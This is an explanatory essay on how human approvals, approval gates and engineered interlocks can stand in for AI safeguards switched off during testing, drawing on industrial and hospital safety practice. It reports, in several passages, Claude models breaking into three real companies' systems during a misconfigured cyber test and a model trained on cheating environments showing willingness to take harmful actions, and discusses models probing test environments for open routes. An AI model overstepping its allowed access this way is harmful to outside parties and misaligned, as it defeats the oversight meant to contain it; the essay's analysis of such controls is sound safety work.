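# Human approval and engineered interlocks when AI safeguards are switched off

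## Approval rules, approval gates and interlocks

AI developers sometimes run a model with some of its safeguards switched off. They can replace those safeguards with a person who approves or watches the work, or with a mechanism that blocks the run unless set conditions are met. Factories, hospitals and chemical plants have faced the same choice for much longer, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

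In an invented example, a laboratory wants to measure how well a new model can break into computer systems. The team switches off the model's safety classifier, a separate program that reads the model's inputs and outputs and blocks forbidden material, because it would distort the measurement. At 17:30 a supervisor approves the test for four hours. At 18:00 an evening team takes over from the day team, so people who did not ask for the approval run the test for the remaining three and a half hours. The approval lapses at 21:30 whether or not the test has finished.

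The supervisor's approval is a *compensating control*, a temporary or alternative measure that replaces an absent or disabled safeguard. Compensating controls can be administrative or engineered. An *administrative control* works only if people follow a rule, procedure or sign-off, while an *engineered control* is built into equipment or software and acts whether or not people remember it. To compensate for the missing classifier, the laboratory could have an engineer watch the live transcripts all evening, which is an administrative control, or disconnect the test machines from the internet, which is an engineered one.

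An *approval rule* is a policy that requires consent, with nothing in the system to stop a person who skips it. For example, the laboratory's handbook might require a supervisor's consent for any test without the classifier, while the launch command works for anyone who types it. With an *approval gate*, the launch command checks for a recorded consent from an authorised supervisor and does not start the test without one. An *interlock* blocks or stops an operation unless a set condition holds, no matter who requests or approves it. In the laboratory, it might check that the test machine has no route to the outside network, and end the run if one opens.

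An approval gate works much like an interlock, except that its condition is a person's recorded decision instead of a state of the machinery. It is therefore as reliable as software at checking that someone approved an action, but whether the approval was wise depends on the supervisor's judgment.

### Why developers switch safeguards off

The best documented reason for switching safeguards off is measurement. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it runs cybersecurity tests without its public models' safeguards to learn what the underlying model can do. If a classifier blocks an attack program halfway through, the testers can't tell whether the model could have finished it. The post adds that this practice is safe only if the test environment is properly contained.

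When safeguards are "switched off", some usually remain on. The models in those tests ran without the classifiers and monitoring that guard against misuse, but they kept their safety training. Anthropic sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training. If an approval is worded only as "safeguards disabled", it is unclear which of these two situations the supervisor has accepted.

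According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), some outside partners also work with reduced safeguards, for testing and defensive security work. The same post describes a research use, in which Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 training environments where earlier models had cheated or could have cheated, to study the effects of training without the usual protections. The resulting model showed a willingness to take potentially harmful actions to succeed at a task. In the tests that revealed this, a second language model simulated the result of every tool call, an engineered control that confined the attacks to simulated machines.

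Urgent repair is a third reason to switch off a safeguard, though Anthropic's two posts describe no case of it. If a classifier starts rejecting harmless requests or disrupts a whole service, engineers may have to switch it off while they fix it. Unlike the other two reasons, urgent repair is unscheduled, so whoever approves switching the classifier off has had no chance to prepare a substitute.

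### Four hard cases

The definitions become less clear when applied to ordinary software. A useful test is whether the operation would still go ahead if the person involved forgot the safety step or decided to skip it.

Safety specialists classify "are you sure?" pop-ups differently. *Pharmaceutical Interventions for Inpatients with Liver Cirrhosis and Liver Transplantation*, a review of hospital studies, gives software that warns a prescriber about an overdose as an example of an engineering control. Johnson (2024), in *The Hierarchy of Controls as a Risk Management Tool*, groups warnings with procedures and protective equipment, as measures that depend on the worker. Johnson's classification fits the definitions used here better, because the software only displays a message, and the person who already wanted to proceed can do so with one click. The pop-up is not an approval gate either,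 since nobody else has to consent. It would become one if it required a supervisor's credentials.

Many software teams use an approval gate in their code repository, so that nobody can merge a change until a second engineer has recorded an approval. Medicine has a close parallel. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, sorted 42 safety measures planned by clinical teams in four British hospitals. They classed prescribing software that held a prescription until a pharmacist had checked it as an engineering control, and a pharmacist who cross-checked medicines on the ward as an administrative one. The two checks draw on much the same expertise, but if the pharmacist is away, the software still holds the prescription, whereas work on the ward can carry on without the check. Two of the researchers sorted the measures independently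 and agreed on 85.7 per cent of them, so the distinction is not always easy to draw.

An approval gate cannot make an engineer read a change before approving it, and the repository accepts the approval either way. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe automated systems in which people are present only to "check a box", because the designers never built the system to use their judgement. In such a system, the gate is an engineered control that enforces approval, but the human review, an administrative control, adds no protection.

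An interlock with an override key is an engineered control only until somebody turns the key. Turning it is a *bypass*, the deliberate disabling of a safeguard or interlock, temporarily or permanently, and during a bypass the only protection is whatever rules govern the key. If the key is left permanently in the switch, there is effectively no interlock. *What is a safety ‘control’?*, a 2026 systematic review by Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell, reports a strict definition of a "direct control" which requires, among other things, that the control remain effective despite unintentional human error during the work. An interlock with a key can meet that requirement, because it can be defeated by a decision but not by forgetting. Whether the override matters therefore depends on whether the laboratory is more concerned about an engineer who forgets to seal the network or one who wants to finish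 before the evening team arrives.

The last case, which is specific to AI, is a system prompt (the standing text that a developer places ahead of a model's task) stating that the model has no internet access. As a description, this statement is not a control, because it does not block a connection, and it can do harm if it is false. In the tests that Anthropic reviewed in July 2026, the prompt said there was no access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online. Claude models treated real companies' systems as part of the exercise and broke into three of them. Anthropic now asks testers to phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment.

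An instruction to a model is an administrative control, like a rule that an employee must follow. Manheim and Homewood count the system prompt among the controls that developers put in place beforehand, and they add that a user can circumvent it by reaching the model another way and substituting a different prompt. The equivalent engineered control is to run the model on a machine with no outside network connection. The wording of the prompt then matters much less, because the model cannot reach other systems even if it disregards the prompt.

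### The hierarchy of controls

Workplace safety has a standard order of preference for controls. The version from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, set out in CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, has five levels:

1. *Elimination* removes the hazard at its source.
2. *Substitution* puts something safer in its place.
3. *Engineering controls* keep the hazard from reaching people, for instance with barriers or ventilation.
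4. *Administrative controls* change how people work, through training, job rotation or limits on who may enter an area.
5. *Personal protective equipment* covers the worker: gloves, respirators, hard hats.

In the 17:30 example, elimination would mean not running the test, or finding a way to learn the same thing with the classifier on. The laboratory might substitute a weaker model for part of the work. A sealed network belongs to the third level and the supervisor's approval to the fourth. Protective equipment has no obvious equivalent, though *Clear, Compelling Arguments (2026)*, a paper on how to argue that a frontier AI system is safe, compares a model's guardrails with protective equipment in a nuclear plant, since both reduce a risk that nobody could remove. The comparison is limited because workers have to put on protective equipment such as gloves, whereas a classifier screens every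 request until somebody turns it off.

Engineering controls rank above administrative controls because they require less effort from people. CDC explains that the upper three levels control exposure "without significant human interaction", whereas administrative controls and protective equipment need continuing effort from workers and supervisors. It says the best engineering controls prevent users from modifying or interfering with them, need little action from the user, and do not make the work harder. An interlock that slows every test fails the last criterion, which gives users a motive to bypass it. CDC says the lower levels are still useful while an employer is putting better controls in place. A laboratory that is about to run a test and has no sealed network is in roughly that position.

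The order is a design principle and is not based on measured effects. Raheemy and colleagues trace one of its earliest formal versions to an American accident-prevention manual of 1955, which told employers to eliminate the hazard, to guard it if they could not eliminate it, and to protect the operator if they could not guard it. They also cite a study by Barnett, who examined 66 publications and 21 versions of the hierarchy and concluded that such rankings generally came from consensus or speculation rather than scientific research. The versions also differ. One American standard adds warnings as a separate level above administrative controls, and another, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *The Administrative Hierarchy of Controls* (2024), places "avoidance" above elimination. The same article proposes ranking administrative controls among themselves, which makes sense because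 the label covers so much.

The ranking began as consensus, but the best evidence on outcomes supports its order. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) pooled 100 studies covering 120 safety measures. Engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches did, especially where they worked without a "decision-to-use" by people at the workplace. Likewise, a sealed environment for testing AI loses part of its advantage if engineers can choose whether to use it. The review's search ended in July 2015, and only about a third of the studies were of high quality. Its evidence on administrative controls was insufficient or limited, and researchers have seldom measured approvals at all, so the result should not be read as a verdict on approvals. The review also gives no figure for how much better an interlock is than an approval.

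Liberati and colleagues go further and argue that the hierarchy lacks validity in clinical settings. They classified 42 planned hospital measures, 35 of which the hierarchy treats as administrative and therefore weak. They object that a label such as "training" covers anything from a lecture to a full simulation, and that a control's effect depends on how well it fits the hazard and whether the organisation supports it. They did not follow patients, so their study does not show that administrative controls perform well. Their caution about fit is sound, though. A network interlock will not detect that a test is ill-conceived, but a supervisor who reads the plan might.

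Applying the ranking to AI requires some care. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) draw much of their framework in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* from general safety standards, observing that most AI-specific risk standards predate today's general-purpose systems. Those general standards were developed for hazards, such as saw blades, that do not look for gaps in their guards. Anthropic notes that cybersecurity tests favour models that probe their surroundings and work around obstacles, so an engineered control for such a test has to withstand the model as well as the people who run the test. The human weaknesses behind the ranking are the same in a laboratory as in a factory, so the case for preferring engineered mechanisms to people's memory still holds. The size of the benefit is less certain in AI than in the workplaces that Dyreborg and colleagues studied.

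### Controls as written and controls as they operate

The discussion so far has assumed that controls work as described. A legal commentary published on Mondaq separates three things that people call a "control": the stated control, or the expectation in a policy or contract; the operating control, or the mechanism that carries it out; and the evidence that the mechanism worked on a given occasion. Auditors have long made similar distinctions. The commentary warns that a policy may require approval while the workflow makes approval automatic.

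In the 17:30 example, the stated control might be "Tests without the classifier require a supervisor's approval." The operating control also depends on whether the supervisor knew which model was being tested and which safeguards were off, and whether she could refuse without trouble. If the launch script copies her name from the previous night's run, the operating control is gone, although the stated one is unchanged. The evidence is the 17:30 log entry, which can show that a supervisor's account recorded consent but not what she had read beforehand.

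Mondaq's commentary suggests testing a control through eight elements: trigger, actor, information, authority, timing, evidence, response and feedback. Timing is especially important because consent before a test can prevent an action, while a review of the transcripts the next morning can only detect one. The phrase "human review" in a policy may mean either. Manheim and Homewood similarly use "control" only for measures that act before or during operation, and call after-the-fact review "oversight".

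Engineered controls can also exist on paper but not in practice. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that blocking filters had been off for contractor chats over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody has to remember to use a filter, but someone has to connect it to the right traffic and check that it stays connected. In its guidance, Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the test environment has no internet access. The company says it is also building controls to prevent its own employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

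## What a substitute for a disabled safeguard must achieve

Unlike the classifier, the supervisor's approval in the 17:30 example cannot block anything once the test has begun. Requiring approval can still reduce the same risk, for instance if the supervisor notices that the test machine has a route to the outside network and refuses. Factories and chemical plants regularly remove guards and switch off safety systems for testing and repair, so they have had to answer in writing whether such a substitute reduces the risk enough.

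Two sets of rules are useful here. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates how workers isolate a machine from its power before they service it. An international standard, IEC 61511, covers the automatic shutdown systems of refineries and chemical plants. Between them, they suggest five tests for a substitute:

1. *Equal risk reduction.* The risk is no higher with the substitute than it was with the original safeguard.
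2. *Independence.* The mistake that the substitute has to catch does not also disable the substitute.
3. *A time limit.* The arrangement ends at a stated hour unless someone renews it.
4. *A named owner.* One identifiable person is responsible for the substitute while it is in use.
5. *A return to normal.* Somebody restores the original safeguard, checks it, and tells the people who rely on it.

### When a tag may replace a lock

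Before a mechanic reaches into a press, someone has to cut the power and make sure nobody restores it. *Lockout* means fixing a padlock or similar device to the switch or valve so that nobody can operate it until the lock comes off. *Tagout* means attaching a warning label there, such as "Do Not Operate". The lock is an engineered control and the tag is an administrative one, because anyone who ignores the tag can still start the machine. OSHA's lockout/tagout rule also applies during normal production if a worker has to remove or bypass a guard. In that case the lock is a compensating control for the guard, and the tag is a weaker candidate.

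Locks have been the default since OSHA introduced the rule in its notice *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989). Under the rule's text, in OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (2019), the employer uses a tag if the switch cannot take a lock. If it can, the employer may use a tag only after demonstrating that this is as safe as using a lock. To do so, the employer must follow the tagging procedure fully and add further measures. The rule's examples are all physical: removing part of the circuit, blocking the controlling switch, opening an extra disconnecting device or taking the handle off a valve. By this reasoning, a signed approval in the laboratory would not be equivalent to a sealed network on its own, but it might be if a cable were also unplugged.

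The allowance for machines that cannot take a lock covers fewer machines over time, because since 2 January 1990 employers who install, replace or substantially repair a machine have had to make sure that its isolating switches accept a lock. A laboratory could treat its launch software the same way, relying on a written approval rule for now and adding an approval gate when it is next rebuilt.

OSHA requires employers who use warning tags to teach workers the tags' weaknesses, including that they provide no physical restraint and "may evoke a false sense of security". Push buttons and selector switches do not count as isolation because they act only through the control circuit. A software setting that turns off network use in a model's tools is comparable to a push button, while removing the network connection is comparable to opening the main disconnect switch.

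Each lock or tag shows who applied it, and normally only that worker may remove it. If the worker is absent, the employer may remove it, but must verify the absence, make all reasonable efforts to contact the worker, and make sure the worker knows about the removal before returning to work. When a crew works on one machine, each member adds a personal lock to a shared device, so the power stays off until the last person has finished. Before restoring power, workers inspect the machine and check that everyone is clear. The employer also needs a procedure for transferring protection at shift changes.

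The closest parallel to an AI test is the procedure for running a machine briefly in the middle of a repair. Workers clear away their tools, move everyone out of the area, remove the locks, run the test, cut the power again and put the locks back. Nobody stays inside the machine while a colleague keeps watch. The equivalent for the laboratory would be to remove whatever the model could damage, such as live credentials or routes to other companies' systems, before switching off the classifier. A watcher would supplement that step rather than replace it.

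### Bypassing an automatic shutdown

A *safety instrumented function* is an automatic protective action in a process plant. A sensor detects a dangerous condition, a controller processes the signal, and a valve or switch brings the plant to a safe state. IEC 61511 (International Electrotechnical Commission, 2016) is the process-industry version of a broader standard for such systems. Plants bypass these functions to test them, to replace a failed sensor, or to start up while readings are still outside their normal range.

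Elliott's paper *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?* gives the standard's main clauses on bypasses. It was written for Schneider Electric, which sells bypass software. A plant may keep running with a device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that compensating measures are in place and provide "adequate risk reduction". Operators must know what to do before and during the bypass and before removing it, and how long it may last. A key lock or password must protect the bypass switch. The standard also recommends that designers consider enforcing the time limit and capping the number of simultaneous bypasses.

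"Adequate" is a looser requirement than OSHA's "equivalent". *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, guidance from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, calls for measures sufficient to address any "risk gap" that the bypass creates. It also suggests installing redundant devices so that engineers can repair one without disabling the whole function.

Total's refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, uses a time limit to combine the looser and the stricter requirement. Under the procedure Deshpande describes in *Safety Instrumented Bypass Management*, a bypass may last up to 60 hours, or five shifts, with extra precautions that the refinery need not quantify. A longer bypass needs a fresh authorisation with a stated number of hours and a justification. Once those hours run out, the refinery must put in place temporary measures or plant modifications that give "an equivalent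 level of protection".

The time limit on a bypass should come from the reliability calculation. Ed Marszal, who heads the consultancy Kenexis and has worked on the American committee for the standard since 1994, explains in a podcast that engineers assume a certain repair time and test duration when they calculate how reliable a safety function is. If a bypass lasts longer than they assumed, the calculation no longer describes the plant. He gives a less rigorous reason for the common 72-hour limit, which is that it lets a failure at 5:30 p.m. on a Friday wait for Monday's day shift. This is one practitioner's recollection, but it suggests that the number was based on staffing and only later included in the risk calculation.

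Short time limits on a bypass protect a refinery partly because dangerous events there are rare. In Deshpande's example, a filling error that could overflow a petrol tank happens about once in ten years, so the chance of one during a 60-hour bypass is roughly 1 in 1,500. An AI laboratory can fit many runs into one evening. If 1 run in 100 has a serious set-up error and the team starts 20 runs before 21:30, the chance of at least one such error is about 18 per cent. Approvals for such tests should therefore limit the number of runs as well as the hours.

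The same tank shows why a substitute must be independent of the safeguard it replaces. Suppose the sensor that should stop the filling has failed and an operator takes over. If her display is fed by the same sensor, she will miss the overflow for the same reason the automatic system would. Deshpande's precautions include comparing the change in level with the flow rate and checking beforehand that the delivery fits into the remaining space. The operator must also confirm that the instrument is faulty before bypassing it. The refinery forbids a bypass when nobody knows the cause of the disturbance.

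British regulators apply a similar test on paper. According to a Health and Safety Laboratory presentation (2016), the Health and Safety Executive would not accept an operator's response as an independent layer if the operator relies on the ordinary control system's sensor and alarm, acts through equipment that belongs to another layer, or has other demands on their time. A laboratory supervisor who relies on the engineer's note that the network is sealed lacks a separate source of information, like the operator who relies on the shared sensor. She would have one if she ran a connection test herself.

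A person who replaces a device also needs instructions as specific as the device's settings. Marszal's list for Kenexis covers which measurement to watch, at what value to act, what action to take, and whether a person can act within the *process safety time*, the interval between the start of a dangerous disturbance and the harm. An engineer watching a model's transcripts would need to know which addresses are outside the test, what sign should end the run, and which command ends it. If the model can reach an outside system within a second, even a careful watcher is too slow. When no compensating measure will work, Kenexis's alternative for a detected fault is to shut the plant down, which in the laboratory means not running the test.

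### Probability of failure on demand

A safeguard and its substitute can be compared by their *probability of failure on demand*. A *demand* is an occasion when a control has to act, such as when a tank is about to overflow or a test is about to start on a machine that is still online. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the control fails on such an occasion. A control with a probability of 0.01 fails on one demand in 100, so it reduces the risk by a factor of 100.

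Engineers sort automatic safety functions into four *safety integrity levels*. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a Norwegian university text, describes these levels as the link between the risk a company will accept and the reliability it must design for. According to Wolters Kluwer (2017), levels 1, 2 and 3 reduce risk by factors of at least 10, 100 and 1,000. The probability of failure on demand is therefore at most 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001.

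*Layer-of-protection analysis* rates people on the same scale. Analysts list the independent barriers between an initial mistake and an accident, and multiply their failure probabilities. A common rule of thumb gives a trained person responding to an alarm a failure probability of about 0.1, the weakest end of level 1. This is a planning convention, not a measured rate. At that figure, a person who replaces a level 2 function lets through at least ten times as many dangerous events, so they fail the test of equal risk reduction unless something else makes up the difference.

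Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA and Human Factors* requires every layer, even one given a credit of 0.1, to be independent, capable of handling the event, maintained, and proven to achieve the claimed probability. It adds that human error is hard to estimate and measure, which is one reason some companies give people no credit at all. A conference paper, *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection*, lists the operator's available time, the operator's training and the alarm's reliability among the factors that determine the credit.

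The Process Improvement Institute (2026) argues that a person can diagnose a false alarm and prevent a needless shutdown, and notes that instruments also fail. This advantage of human approval matters in an AI test if an interlock keeps stopping harmless runs, since a person can tell a faulty reading from a real escape. The argument does not show that a person will notice an escape when no alarm sounds.

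The figure of 0.1 is optimistic for many approvals because the operator in a layer-of-protection analysis gets an alarm and has a prescribed response. A supervisor who approves a test at 17:30 has to find an error in a plan that looks normal, without any sign that one exists. The figure is still useful as an illustration, but it is not evidence about supervisors.

### When the supervisor repeats the engineer's mistake

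Suppose an engineer's set-up error leaves the test machine online in 1 run out of 100, and a supervisor who checks independently misses 10 per cent of such errors. The chance that an error gets through is then 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001 per run. Multiplying these numbers is valid only if the engineer's mistake doesn't affect whether the supervisor catches it. If both use a checklist that omits the second network card, the supervisor is likely to overlook it too.

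This is *dependence*, the degree to which one person's error makes the same error by a second person more likely. The standard way to calculate it comes from Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook for nuclear power plants, which sets out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) lists the handbook's five formulas. In the table, *N* is the probability that the supervisor would miss the error if she checked independently, and the last two columns apply the formulas to the laboratory.

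| Dependence | Chance that the supervisor misses the error | With *N* = 0.1 | Undetected errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.10 | 0.0010 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 0.145 | 0.0015 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 0.23 | 0.0023 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 0.55 | 0.0055 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 0.0100 |

All five formulas have the form *a* + (1 − *a*)*N*, where *a* is the degree of dependence. One interpretation is that the supervisor repeats the engineer's failure in a share *a* of cases and checks as well as she would alone in the rest. In the handbook, *a* is 1/20 for low dependence, 1/7 for moderate and 1/2 for high.

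Under these formulas, making a supervisor more careful helps surprisingly little if dependence is high. If training reduced *N* from 0.1 to 0.01, a highly dependent supervisor would still miss 50.5 per cent of the errors, down from 55. Reducing her dependence from high to low, without improving her skill, would cut the figure from 55 to 14.5 per cent. Analysts choose the level of dependence by judging how closely the two tasks are related in function and place, and how soon one follows the other. A supervisor who signs at the engineer's desk, from the engineer's checklist, minutes after the set-up, would probably rate as highly dependent. A separate way of testing the connection would help her more than another reminder to be careful.

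An interlock that fails once in 100 demands would let through 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, errors per run. That is a tenth of the figure for the independent supervisor and less than a fiftieth of the figure for the highly dependent one. But the test of independence applies to machines as well as to people, and an interlock may fail it if the same engineer configures both the interlock and the network. Suppose 1 set-up error in 10 also disables the interlock, perhaps because the network and the interlock read the same wrong configuration file. The interlock's failure probability then rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.109, and about 0.0011 errors per run get through, slightly more than with an independent supervisor.

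### An interlock with occasional bypasses

If people bypass an interlock for a share *b* of the time and a person takes over during that share, the average probability of failure on demand is

(1 − *b*) × *p*(interlock) + *b* × *p*(human).

Suppose an interlock fails once in 100 demands and is bypassed 2 per cent of the time, or about a week per year. If an independent supervisor who misses 10 per cent of errors replaces it during the bypass, the average probability of failure per demand is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0118, only a little worse than the 0.01 of an interlock that is never bypassed. If the supervisor is highly dependent and misses 55 per cent of errors, the average is 0.0208, about double that of an interlock that is never bypassed, and more than half of it comes from the week of bypass. With no substitute, the average is 0.0298.

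Bypasses account for a larger share of failures as the interlock becomes more reliable. If the laboratory bought an interlock that fails only once in 1,000 demands, the average with the highly dependent supervisor would still be about 0.012, twelve times the interlock's own figure. A tenfold improvement in the interlock would therefore improve the average less than twofold. The share *b* can also grow without anyone deciding to increase it, for example when a bypass stays on after the people who requested it go home. If *b* reached 10 per cent, the average for the original interlock and the highly dependent supervisor would be 0.064.

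The formula assumes that demands are equally frequent with and without the bypass. A cybersecurity test violates this assumption because the team switches protections off while it asks the model to attack something. If demands were ten times as frequent during the bypass, 2 per cent of the time would contain about 17 per cent of the demands. The average would then be 0.025 with the independent supervisor and 0.10 with the highly dependent one. It is safer to define *b* as the share of demands that fall within bypasses, if that share can be estimated.

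A good annual average can also hide the risk during a bypass, when the highly dependent supervisor misses 55 per cent of errors. This is why the rules for process plants require compensating measures for each bypass as well as a calculation of average reliability.

### How far to trust the figures

The THERP values are poorly supported. Yang and Park report that the handbook documents no technical basis for the degrees of dependence and recommended revising them when data became available. But analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. The method was designed for control-room tasks in nuclear plants, with written procedures and trained crews. An AI laboratory may have neither, and a supervisor under time pressure will probably have a higher miss rate than the nominal figure.

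Yang and Park have begun to replace the assumptions with measurements. They estimated dependence for eight pairs of actions by student operators starting up a simulated nuclear plant. The estimates ranged from about 20 to 100 per cent, well above the handbook's 5 per cent for low dependence. However, each pair had only 12 to 16 trials and one or two joint failures. If the researchers left out pairs that never failed together, the estimates are too high. Both actions in a pair also came from the same participant, so the data do not directly measure how one person's mistake affects another's check. Dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions used different parts of the display, which fits the advice to give the supervisor her own source of information.

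The ranking in the laboratory example does not depend much on the exact human figure. If an independent supervisor missed anywhere from 2 to 50 per cent of errors, between 0.0002 and 0.005 errors per run would get through, still more than the 0.0001 for an independent interlock. The ranking depends more on the assumptions about the interlock. Lundteigen notes that reliability calculations cannot always include *systematic faults*, which come from mistakes in design or configuration rather than random wear. An interlock that monitors the wrong network card fails every time until somebody notices, rather than once in 100 demands, so a laboratory has to test the interlock on the actual machine before it can claim any failure rate. The lockout rule similarly requires workers to verify that the power is off before they start.

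More fundamentally, the arithmetic assumes that demands are random events, which is false when a model probes for gaps. Suppose a filter blocks 99 of 100 possible routes out of the test environment. A random attempt gets out 1 per cent of the time, but a model that tries every route will find the open one. Even if each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 63 per cent.

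Industrial engineers already treat accidents and attacks separately. Elliott describes a cybersecurity standard, IEC 62443, whose security levels are distinct from safety integrity levels. Security level 1 covers accidental misuse, and levels 2 to 4 cover deliberate misuse by increasingly skilled, well-resourced and motivated attackers. A control can therefore have a low probability of failure on demand but little resistance to an attacker. There is no established way to convert between the two scales, and nobody has calibrated either on AI models.

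The objection affects some parts of the calculation more than others. Forgetting to disconnect a network card is an ordinary human mistake, so the error probabilities are a reasonable guide to how often a run starts with an open connection. They do not measure how likely the model is to use that connection. If a test rewards finding a way in, a cautious laboratory should assume that the model will use any open connection, and should compare substitutes by how often they leave one open.

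## How much a second person's approval catches

The comparison between supervisors and interlocks assumed that an independent supervisor misses 10 per cent of errors. For a real supervisor to do that well, four premises have to hold:

1. She sees the facts that would reveal the error.
2. She has the time and skill to recognise it.
3. She judges for herself instead of adopting the engineer's conclusion.
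4. She can refuse, and her refusal stops the test.

An error gets through if any of these four premises fails. Suppose each one holds in 90 per cent of the cases in which the earlier ones hold. The supervisor then catches 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent, of the errors and misses 34 per cent. For her to miss only 10 per cent, each premise would have to hold in about 97 per cent of those cases.

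The most useful measurements come from hospitals and from *coding agents*, which are AI systems that write software. In hospitals, a second nurse often checks a medicine before a patient receives it. Coding agents ask a developer's permission before they run certain commands. Both checks differ from the 17:30 approval, because the nurse compares the medicine with a written prescription and the developer approves many small steps rather than one plan for an evening.

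### What the approver can see

Most permission prompts from coding agents give the developer little information to judge by. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line, and some products ask only whether to allow "this action". Some products offer fuller displays for file edits and whole plans, such as a before-and-after view of the file or an outline of the plan, but not for individual commands.

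A developer can read every word of a command and still not know what it will do. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an agent asks to run a set-up script. The request looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 reports analysed in that paper, 31 involved uninformative approvals like this one, 80 involved automatic approval, and some involved both. Some users had switched on automatic approval to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

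The laboratory supervisor has the same problem if the request names a configuration file but doesn't say whether the test machine has a route to the outside network. She could read the request carefully and still approve a test she would have refused if she had known about the route.

### Time and skill

A second check catches some errors more reliably than others. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), Koyama, Maddox and colleagues reviewed 13 hospital studies, including a simulation with 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses. The experimenters randomly assigned each pair to give a drug that required a double-check or one that did not, and planted a wrong vial and a wrong dose. Double-checking caught every wrong vial, compared with 54 per cent for single checking. It caught 33 per cent of the wrong doses, compared with 9 per cent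 for single checking.

The gap probably exists because anyone can read the name on a vial, but a checker has to repeat the calculation to find a wrong dose. The comparison between single and double checks is imperfect because the two groups handled different drugs. With so few pairs, the difference for doses could also be due to chance. If the same pattern holds for AI safeguards, a supervisor will usually notice that a request names the wrong model but will often miss a firewall rule that leaves one route open.

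Checkers under pressure may do worse still. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* counted 29 errors that nurses could have intercepted at the double-check, and all 29 reached the patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the faulty step but did not recognise it as wrong. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, another simulation, participants completed a median of one of the seven items in a double-check. Only 48 per cent checked the dose, the item checked most often.

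Part of the explanation is that careful checking is slow. A systematic review, *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, lists interruptions, high workloads, crowded rooms and the lack of a second nurse among the main obstacles. In a children's hospital in Sydney, the second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check. At that pace, a supervisor who checked 20 test runs in an evening would need more than two of the four hours her approval covers.

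### Independent judgement

The Sydney hospital also has the most detailed record of how independently people check. Trained observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children on nine wards in 2016. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared each dose with the patient's records and counted the errors.

Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses, meaning that neither nurse could tell the other what to expect. The policy explained this at length and included a flow chart. Nurses checked independently for 36 of these doses (1.0 per cent). For 92.5 per cent, they did a *primed* check, in which one nurse gave the other information that could influence her, such as the name of the drug. The remaining 6.5 per cent had an incomplete check or none.

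These mandatory checks had no detectable benefit. The error rate was 72 per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without. These rates are so high because the count included any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher. The result is evidence against primed checks, but it provides almost no evidence about independent ones, because 36 cases are too few to analyse.

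Where the policy left the decision to the nurses, they double-checked about a quarter of the doses. Those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest. Nurses who asked for a check tended to be less experienced, which suggests they asked when they were unsure. They were also less likely to be doing two things at once, which may explain some of the difference despite the statistical adjustment. A check may still work better when someone has a specific doubt than when a rule requires it for every dose.

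Koyama and colleagues found little evidence to counter the Sydney result. They rated only three of the 13 studies they reviewed as good. One, which followed 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital, linked double-checking to 56 per cent lower odds of an error. The second was the simulation with planted errors, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the policy. No study measured harm to patients. The largest trial covered 129,234 doses and recorded 2.12 errors per 1,000 with two nurses and 2.98 with one, but it relied partly on staff to report their own mistakes.

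The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American organisation that recommends double-checks for selected high-risk medicines, replied to the review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*. It agreed that good studies are lacking but did not accept this as a reason to give up the practice. Nearly half of the 13 studies had measured only compliance, so they could not have found a benefit. ISMP is right that nobody has shown independent checks to be useless, but for a laboratory it is more relevant that a clear written policy produced an independent check one time in a hundred. A supervisor who is only told to "check independently" will probably get a briefing from the engineer first.

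Priming is so common partly because colleagues naturally talk this way. An engineer who says "the network's sealed, I just need your sign-off" is being helpful, but he has also told the supervisor what to find. This is one way two people's errors become dependent. *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a commentary by the lawyer Htin, describes a remedy in which a judge must record her own reasoning before seeing a computer's risk score. Similarly, a supervisor could write down which connections the test machine should have, and look at the actual ones, before opening the engineer's request.

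### When a second person makes the first less careful

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding people can make a system less safe. He gave three reasons, writing about guards at nuclear sites. Each extra guard is another possible traitor. People may shirk because they expect somebody else to do the work. An organisation that feels better protected may also take bigger risks.

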